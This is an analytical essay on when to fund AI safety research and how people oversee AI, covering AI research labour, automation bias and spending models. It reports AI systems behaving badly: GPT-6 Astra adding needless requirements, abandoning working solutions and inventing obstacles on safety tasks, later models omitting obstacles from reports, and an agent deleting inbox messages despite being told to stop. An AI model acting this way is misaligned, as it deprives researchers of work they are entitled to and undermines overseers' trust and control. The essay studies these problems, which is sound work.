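A funder might accept that AI capability could soon rise sharply but see no need to start safety research now, because the same AI could do it later. This is an objection to the last of the five premises, that the labour available during the rise will not fill the gap.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety for the two years before a sharp rise. AI then supplies the equivalent of 100,000 equally good researchers for six months. People have contributed 2,000 researcher-years and AI 50,000, so the early work makes up

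2,000/(2,000 + 50,000) ≈ 4%

of the total. At $200,000 per researcher-year, the foundation's $5 million would buy 25 of those 52,000 researcher-years. The figures are invented, but once AI can do the work, a company could easily have far more AI researchers than human ones. Much of the work is also of a kind that companies are already automating. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that safety researchers, like other machine-learning engineers, spend much of their time writing and debugging code, running models and finding good training data.

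The objection gets stronger if work is worth more during takeoff than before it, and there are good reasons to think it would be. Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments tend to regulate what they can see, and the public learns to cope with AI partly by using it. If an hour of work during takeoff were worth ten times as much as an hour now, a ratio Ord thought plausible for specific research done in 2014, the early share would fall from 4% to 0.4%.

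Some people would accept less time before takeoff to get more time during it. They think developing AI quickly now uses up spare computing power that could otherwise cause a sudden jump in capability. If this removed a year before takeoff and added six months during it, the trade would be worthwhile as long as time during takeoff was more than twice as valuable as time before it. But the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so no company can guarantee the extra six months.

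### What the 4% leaves out

The calculation assumes that people can use everything AI produces. Suppose people have to approve the results, and all 1,000 human researchers do nothing else for six months. That gives them 500 researcher-years to check 50,000 researcher-years of work, or about 20 hours for each year's worth. If a proper check takes a tenth as long as the research, they can approve only 5,000 researcher-years of it. The early human work is then 29% of the usable total.

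| Share of AI labour that people can use | Usable researcher-years from AI | Early human work as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 29% |
| 1% | 500 | 80% |

AI researchers also run on chips that a company could use to improve its models instead. If the company gives safety a fifth of its AI labour and half of the results pass the checks, the usable share of that labour is again 10% of the total. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them, so 100,000 monitored AI researchers would need about as many chips as 120,000 unmonitored ones.

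Companies can bear that burden, and they sometimes put safety first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring, according to Mowshowitz. It had also paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. A company might find this much harder if it saw a competitor pulling ahead.

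Some steps also have to wait for others, so in the five-step programme for detecting deliberately poor work, even unlimited labour would finish only two steps in six months.

Finally, early work can make later work more productive. If the 2,000 early researcher-years made the AI labour 4% more productive, that gain would add the equivalent of another 2,000 researcher-years. So if a project aims to help people use AI labour well, its share of the total labour is a poor guide to its value.

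### Carlsmith's case for AI labour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next AI safe, judge its risks and hold back development when necessary. If AI speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce people, he expects disaster unless the safety problem is fairly easy or the world slows AI development a lot.

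Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but not yet able to disempower humanity. If the world can slow down only for a limited time, he thinks this period is a promising point to do it, because AI labour could make good use of the extra months. But he accepts that progress may be too fast for anyone to benefit from the sweet spot. The sweet spot may not even exist, if the first AI capable enough to help is also capable enough to take over.

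Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from the same year, is about building AI that does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith argues that building such AI is no harder than building a superintelligence people can trust, and probably much easier. If people could build a trustworthy superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researchers first and finish faster with their help.

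He sets three conditions:

1. People can tell good alignment research from bad, including research they can't test by experiment or proof.
2. The AI systems don't scheme to undermine the research, or people can get safe, expert-level work out of them even if they do.
3. People provide enough time, data, computing power, money and staff.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at meeting all three, but that failure on any of them is worryingly plausible.

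Others think AI labour will be unsafe or useless until people have made radical progress on alignment. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed in early 2024 that even the human researchers of the time were not capable enough to make that progress, and that humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. If they are right, neither early human research nor later AI labour is likely to be enough, and the world would need a long pause.

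### Which research people can check

Some research can be judged by a simple score, such as pretraining loss. Evaluation is harder in most of science, where researchers have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which no experiment or proof can yet settle. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and in fields like philosophy they often go on disagreeing.

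Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat and vary such an experiment as fast as computers can run it, often with less computing power than capability research needs. Other alignment research is conceptual, including an overall strategy for making superintelligence safe and part of a safety case, which is the argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

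Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If they succeeded, their way of supervising the model would have worked on a subject they could not judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find mistakes they had missed.

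People can also judge the AI that produced the research. If a model is trained on easy physics problems and then does well on medium ones, that is some evidence of how it will do on hard ones that nobody can check. But a scheming model could behave well on every problem it expected people to check.

One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that capability research may be easier to automate. The success of capability work eventually shows in revenue or chip production, while people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to decide whether alignment work has succeeded. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment research, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it relies on a flawed safety case.

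Pachocki also expects safety research to gain less from AI than capability research does. In OpenAI's November post, he wrote that AI will contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as AI could make possible. This is a notable concession because his company would benefit commercially from that acceleration.

The mathematical results of 2026 support Carlsmith's optimism about research that is easy to check. AI could probably solve many mathematical problems in alignment theory if someone stated them precisely. But a proof checker can't check whether solving a problem would make a real system safer.

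### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which developers build AI agents for experimental alignment work and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that isn't scheming can still do bad safety research, and GPT-6 Astra seems to be an example.

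In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary requirements to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, to present the task as either safety research or capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

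Open refusals explain little of the gap of 6 percentage points, which fell to 5 when OpenAI excluded them and to 4.7 when it also excluded cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Safety researchers often ask for things that look harmful, such as help in training a model to evade a monitor.

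The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that one of the automatic graders used in this training tended to rate covert underperformance above both openly refusing the task and finishing it. OpenAI could not determine whether this grader caused the problem. If it did, developers may be able to prevent the problem in later models by correcting the training.

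Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions to the study. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Nate Soares of MIRI said that a surprise like this shows developers don't understand their models and should back off from letting AI improve itself. Hobbhahn could be right about the motive and Soares about the danger. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the underperformance in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it, and the company investigated because several researchers had complained.

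The lost labour alone would barely weaken the case for waiting. If AI did only 10/16 as much safety work as it could, the 50,000 researcher-years in the example would shrink to about 31,000, and early human work would still be only 6% of the total. The concealment is more harmful, because if an experiment fails when the model didn't really try, researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it.

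A model can also behave better in general and still be a worse safety researcher. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

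### Safety research that AI has helped with

Public examples from 2026 of AI producing useful safety research are modest. The clearest comes from OpenAI's own account of Astra. A researcher using Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then made quick progress after switching to another model. AI can therefore do a substantial part of a safety project, and a team with several models can replace one that performs badly. But a person had to notice the problem and make the switch.

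AI also does a lot of routine work in safety research. Carlsmith noted in 2025 that it was already helping to label the parts of neural networks, search transcripts for signs of deception and monitor other models' reasoning. This saves time, but people still decide what to look for.

AI may do better at protecting the rest of the world from dangerous systems. Carlsmith counts cybersecurity as safety work because secure software would make it harder for a rogue AI to steal computing power or copy itself to other machines. AI is already good at finding vulnerabilities, and people can check whether a reported flaw is real. A funder could reasonably leave much of this work until AI can do it more cheaply, except where attackers will use AI to find the flaws first.

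These examples fall far short of the 100,000 independent researchers in the calculation, but they are weak evidence about 2028 because agents are improving quickly. The foundation can reasonably expect AI to do a large part of experimental safety research within a few years, but it has much less reason to count on AI for strategies and safety cases.

### Work that still needs an early start

If most of the labour will come from AI, early money does the most good by making more of that labour usable. In the example, better checks that raised the usable share from 10% to 20% would add 5,000 researcher-years, two and a half times as much as all the early human work. A $5 million project that raised the share only from 10% to 10.1% would add 50 researcher-years, twice as many as it paid for.

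Such a project could build a collection of safety studies with planted errors and measure how often different checking methods find them. It could also collect research questions whose answers experts know but models have never seen, and write more paired tasks like OpenAI's. Carlsmith warns that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. The experts would need time to write and mark this material, so somebody should start before companies need it. The project would have to keep the tests private, because a model trained on the answers would look better than it was.

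Some preparation would be premature, which Carlsmith lists as a risk. A tool that helps today's agents run experiments may be useless a year later, when better agents don't need it. Tests based on common research mistakes, such as a missing control group or a conclusion that the data don't support, should stay useful longer than tests based on how one model tends to behave.

Companies also need a plan for handing over the work. Carlsmith asks for "detailed, specific models" of how to do this responsibly, because people may otherwise assume that AI will take care of everything. A useful plan would cover which projects AI should do first, how much computing power the company will reserve for them, who will check the results, and what evidence would make the company stop using a model for safety research. A company will probably find it easier to promise a share of its chips before the rise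 than during it, when every chip could help it stay ahead of its competitors.

The foundation could pay an outside group to rehearse such a plan with current models. The group would give an agent a small safety project, secretly instruct it to leave out an important result, and see whether the company's checks caught the omission.

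## Research on the people who oversee AI

Most checks on AI rely on a person in the end. When a monitor flags a suspicious action or an agent asks for permission, somebody has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a person's attempt to intervene failed. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

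*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard behind every legal regime it examines, and distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission expects these to make up 5–15% of the AI systems on the market, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

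Overseeing AI is hard partly because its mistakes are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues call leading models' abilities "jagged" because the models do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some easy ones. An overseer can't assume that a model that has just solved a hard problem will get the next, simpler step right. Bengio and colleagues also list risks to human autonomy among AI's systemic risks, along with its effects on jobs.

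### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with having people oversee automated systems. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, which is often the hardest part. Operators have to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use, so they are out of practice when the situation is most difficult. A more reliable machine gives its operator even less practice, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

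*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a recent study that fits this account. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors may have lost skill within months, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients may explain some of the drop.

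### Complacency, automation bias and alert fatigue

**Complacency** means paying too little attention because a machine usually works. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Siddique notes in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that psychologists trace complacency to how attention works rather than to carelessness, so telling people to try harder is unlikely to cure it.

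**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Sánchez gives an example of errors of commission in which researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

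**Alert fatigue** sets in when people get so many warnings or requests that they stop considering each one. One American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

AI agents create the same problem when they keep asking for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Many prompts also gave users too little information. A request to run a short command looks routine, but the command may start a script that could do anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing can lead to more requests. It warns developers against treating repeated approval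 as a sign of growing trust, since users may be approving out of habit or tiredness.

### What happens when people check AI output

Having a person check an AI's answers can make the final answers less accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question a language model, which they knew was right most of the time. Their final answers were correct 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

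People can improve an AI's accuracy more if they check only the cases in which its confidence is low. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and paid raters judged 80.6% correctly by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the raters got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

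Jain and colleagues then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict, scored 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. With evidence alone and several raters per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%.

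*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found it harder to benefit from people's judgement. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, many of which involved deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three raters without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

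AI help reduced this advantage. In one condition, Sonnet offered raters up to three possible answers with reasons. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong, which were about a third of the total. A gain of 7 points on the rest roughly cancelled this loss, so overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split the task into steps and filled in most of the answers, produced a similar drop. Raters with help also recognised fewer unsafe plans. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

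Yan's experiment compared three ways of giving an AI agent permission to act. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. About 40% of the unwanted actions got through in the first group, 46% in the second and 60% in the third. People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They answered about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but were no more careful with them.

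### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Show evidence without a verdict | Accuracy up 4 points at first, but no significant benefit after raters had practised | Jain and colleagues |
| Give people only the cases where the AI is unsure | Accuracy up from 87.7% to 89.3% | Jain and colleagues |
| Choose between human and AI answers by confidence and similar signals | On average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone | Shi and colleagues |
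| Show arguments for both answers | No overall gain, but better accuracy where the model was wrong | Recchia and colleagues |
| Offer a bonus for good questioning | No significant effect | Recchia and colleagues |
| Give doctors 20 hours of training about AI | Wrong advice still misled them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison | Sánchez |
| Let users set standing rules | More unwanted actions got through | Yan |
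| Have people decide before they see the AI's answer | Less over-reliance | *Trusting the Tool* |

The result on training is awkward for European law. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it. The duty also falls on the provider, while some causes of the bias, such as workload and motivation, lie with the organisation that uses the system.

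Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Siddique explains why the order could matter in safety engineering, where engineers list the ways a product could cause harm. If AI drafts the list, engineers tend to think within its categories, spend their time checking it, doubt any hazard it left out and get less time from their managers. Siddique's model multiplies these four effects. If each one reduced an engineer's ability to find hazards by 15%, the engineer would keep about 52% of that ability (0.85⁴). Siddique didn't test this theory in an experiment, but companies could do so cheaply by giving half their engineers the AI draft at the start and the other half at the end.

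Remedies also seem to work better where checking is easier than doing the task. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance in such cases but can increase it in others. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

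Shi and colleagues want researchers to study how AI can help people without making them repeat its mistakes, and how to recognise when the person is right and the model is wrong. They want remedies tested on answers that a model gives confidently but wrongly, because a system that sends people only the uncertain cases would never show them these. They also want studies to measure how long people take, since slower checking did not consistently improve accuracy. Finally, they ask whether AI that surpasses people could supply evidence and tests that let people judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

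### How long the research takes

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI shows how long a thorough study can take. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other kind, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms.

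The trial enrolled women from 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Of those 57 months, about 20 went to enrolment, 24 to following up the last women, and 13 to analysis and publication. More clinics could have shortened the enrolment, and more staff might have shortened the analysis, but more money could not have shortened the follow-up, because the researchers had to wait for cancers that screening had missed to appear.

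Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that the trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. Version 2.1 was available to clinics by December 2024, a year before the trial's full results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave 87.1% the highest risk score and the new one 93.5%. Of the cancers that were found between screenings, both gave about 45% the highest score. The update improved the program mainly on cancers that radiologists already caught, so the trial's findings probably still apply to the new version.

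General-purpose AI changed far more. The trial's enrolment ended a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. METR's time horizons grew roughly 70-fold between GPT-4, released the following March, and Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before the trial's full results came out. A trial of people supervising language models over the same period could have ended with results about systems nobody used any more.

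Most research on oversight is quick. Jain and colleagues collected the data for each of their ten comparisons in three days, and Shi and colleagues ran their project through a mentorship programme in spring 2026 and had results by October. A funder could pay for studies like these after a warning of a sharp rise in AI capability. Starting early matters for questions about change over time, such as whether overseers' attention keeps fading after a year, whether their lost skills come back, and how their trust recovers after an accident.

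Starting early also matters because researchers can't make some measurements later. To learn whether AI erodes a skill, they need to know how good people were before they used it. The Polish study was possible because the centres had results from before AI arrived. Researchers are already losing the chance to collect such results for programmers, since many developers in METR's second trial did not want to work without AI. The risk of losing the comparison altogether is a better reason to hurry than the length of the foundation's study.

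### Which findings are likely to last

Some results about oversight are already out of date. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, published in 2025, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already old.

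The people overseeing AI also change. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. By the last round, the evidence display that had helped at first no longer did, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters perform worse. An interface that suits beginners may therefore be wrong for the same people months later, even if the AI stays the same.

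The usual reply is that human attention and trust change slowly, and the evidence mostly supports this. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, then in computer systems that advise doctors, and now find it with language models. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. The weakness seems to lie in how people take advice, so a new kind of AI is unlikely to remove it.

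In 2031, people will therefore probably still follow confident wrong advice and tire of constant requests. But figures for how often they do so, and for which tasks people do better than AI, may not hold for the next generation of models. The error rate is a particular problem. In the radiologists' experiment, the suggested rating was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in real use. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand cases, people may be even less likely to catch that mistake, as Bainbridge's argument suggests.

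To protect its study against this, the foundation could ask the university group to keep the same tasks and measurements for three years while replacing the AI system every few months. The group could also plant errors at several rates, from one in ten to one in a thousand. The results would show how people's attention changes as AI improves, which a study of one system can't show.

### Whether people can keep up at all

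Some people would rather spend the money on automated checks, because AI works too fast for anyone to review. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the person can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Expert review can be even slower. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months over three months on the safety case for a single model. They found serious new concerns, but few organisations could repeat such a review for every release.

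Companies are already moving towards automated checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode in its coding tool, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue. In Yan's experiment, though, automated review let through slightly more unwanted actions than people who approved each action. AI reviewers may also have human-like biases. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether language models that look for security flaws rely too much on the software tools they consult.

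An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of check depend on each other. Suppose 100 agents each take an action every ten seconds for eight hours. Of their 288,000 actions, 20 are harmful. An automated filter catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer then gets 882 alerts, of which 18 are real, and has about half a minute for each.

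If the reviewer stops 60% of the harmful actions they see, as people did when every action needed their approval in Yan's experiment, the company stops about 11 of the 20. Improving the filter to catch 95% would barely change this. Improving the reviewer from 60% to 80% would stop 14. If the company can tolerate losing about 860 harmless actions a day, it should let the filter block everything it flags, which would stop 18 without a reviewer.

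Automated checks make good sense where wrongly blocking an action does little harm. Where it would do a lot of harm, a person has to decide, so research on how people handle rare alarms is worth funding. People are also useful because their mistakes differ from a model's. Shi and colleagues found that errors were less closely correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60). A second model is therefore a poorer replacement for a person than its accuracy alone suggests.

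People may do better with a few important decisions than with thousands of small ones. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues for this in social science, based on a 280-run experiment in which people could withhold approval if they found a critical defect. The experiment did not measure how closely they looked. People also have to check the automated checks. Hundreds of American hospitals used the sepsis system before any independent evaluation, and doctors who saw one alert at a time could not tell how badly it performed overall. Researchers found out by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays.

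### Who pays for this research

Several kinds of organisation fund this research. Shi and colleagues report support from the mentorship programme SPAR, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but give no amounts. Google DeepMind employed the researchers who ran the fact-checking experiments. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the mammography trial. Medical funders like these have good reason to study radiologists, but less reason to study people who supervise AI agents at a software company.

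Short experiments can be cheap. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 in their first study, or about £3,500 for all 192, though researchers' salaries usually cost far more. The foundation therefore doesn't need to commit its whole $5 million at once. It could pay now to recruit participants and measure how well they work without AI, and keep part of the money for experiments on the AI systems they use in 2028.

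## How much to spend, when, and whether to slow capabilities

The foundation has $5 million, and how much of that it should keep for 2028 depends on how much others already spend, how likely AI capability is to rise sharply before then, and whether anyone slows that rise.

### What funders and companies spend

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a call for proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That July, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners opened a £15 million fund for alignment research. Neither figure is a yearly total, and the £15 million excludes what the institute spends on its own researchers.

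Cook and Corlouer (2022) give a broader but older figure in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They assumed that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, had set aside about $4 billion for reducing AI risk, and estimated that these donors spent at most 3% of it a year. That would be at most $120 million a year, including efforts to influence companies and governments as well as research.

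Companies' safety research is harder to price because much of its cost is computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's spending on computing power. If all the rest went to research, safety received about 4% of the total. These figures leave out salaries and depend on what Anthropic counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues called for safety to receive a third of research budgets, more than five times the 6% share.

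In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. A fixed amount like this quickly becomes a smaller share of the total when a company's computing power is growing fast. If the total doubles every six months, a fifth of what the company had in 2023 is only 0.3% of what it has three years later.

Total AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed $400 billion, the GDP of a top-30 economy. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers, so the total overstates spending on new capabilities. Even so, $120 million is only about 0.03% of the total.

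### Splitting a budget between two periods

Suppose safety funders together have a budget of 100 to divide between early and late work. Each period has square-root returns, so four times the money achieves twice as much. Late work is worth twice as much as early work because researchers know more by then. But there is a chance *p* that the sharp rise comes before anyone has used the late money, which would make that money worthless. If funders spend *x* early, the expected value is

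√*x* + 2(1 − *p*)√(100 − *x*).

At the best split, moving one more unit of money in either direction gains nothing. The last unit must therefore be worth the same in both periods:

1/√*x* = 2(1 − *p*)/√(100 − *x*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *x* gives

*x* = 100/(1 + 4(1 − *p*)²).

The last three columns of the table show how much of the best possible value funders would get from simpler plans.

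| Chance that the rise comes first | Best early share | Split evenly | Save everything | Spend everything early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 95% | 89% | 45% |
| 25% | 31% | 98% | 83% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% | 45% | 89% |

The best share to spend early depends heavily on *p*, but an even split loses no more than about 5% at any of the chances in the table. The loss is larger at higher chances, reaching 17% at 90%. Funders who disagree about when AI will take off can therefore agree on a reasonable budget, unless some are almost sure the rise will come first. Saving everything is much riskier. Even if funders were certain that the rise would not come first, they should spend a fifth of the money early, because the first units achieve the most.

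The best split also depends on other assumptions. At a 50% chance, the best early share is 80% if late work is worth no more than early work, and 31% if it is worth three times as much. Earning 10% interest on the saved money lowers the share only from 50% to 48%. If returns diminish more slowly, the best split becomes more extreme. For example, if doubling the money achieves 1.74 times as much instead of 1.41 times, the best early share is 12% at a 25% chance and 97% at a 75% chance.

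A good alarm is a reason to save more money for later. If funders could still get half the value of their late money after the rise began, the best early share at a 50% chance would be 31%, the same as the table gives for a 25% chance. Early work can also come too late, which is another reason to spend less on it. If the rise has a 50% chance of coming before the early work is finished and a 75% chance of coming before the late work is finished, the best early share falls from 80% to 50%. This risk is greatest for long projects such as the foundation's study.

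The foundation also controls only a tiny part of the field's money. If the field as a whole should spend 50% early, the foundation should spend all its money early if everyone else is spending 20%, and save if everyone else is spending 80%.

### Published models of spending

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in which one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence add up to "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model finds the spending plan that maximizes this chance, given a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

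The table shows the approximate share of capital the funder should spend per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI arrives soon, because there is too little time for saving to help, and the slowest if it arrives late. A late arrival lets the funder grow the money until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

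Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their money a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The best plan was usually 5–15% better than spending only the returns on the money, so the exact rate matters less than the range suggests. They also tested a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows AGI is close. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the six months after the alarm made the outcome 36% better. Unexpectedly, it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. One possible reason is that money spent at the last minute achieves more when earlier work has brought the field near the steep part of the curve.

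*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay by Michael Dickens, reaches a more cautious result. In its model, humanity survives if funders have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, but nobody knows how much is enough. Funders choose their spending once a decade and can invest the rest of their money. If the median arrival date is 2050, they should spend at most 3% of their money a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for the first fifty years.

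Cook and Corlouer's earliest case was eight years away when they published, and Dickens's was ten. These timelines are almost the same, but the recommended spending is 25–35% a year in one model and 5% in the other, so the difference in spending must come mainly from other assumptions.

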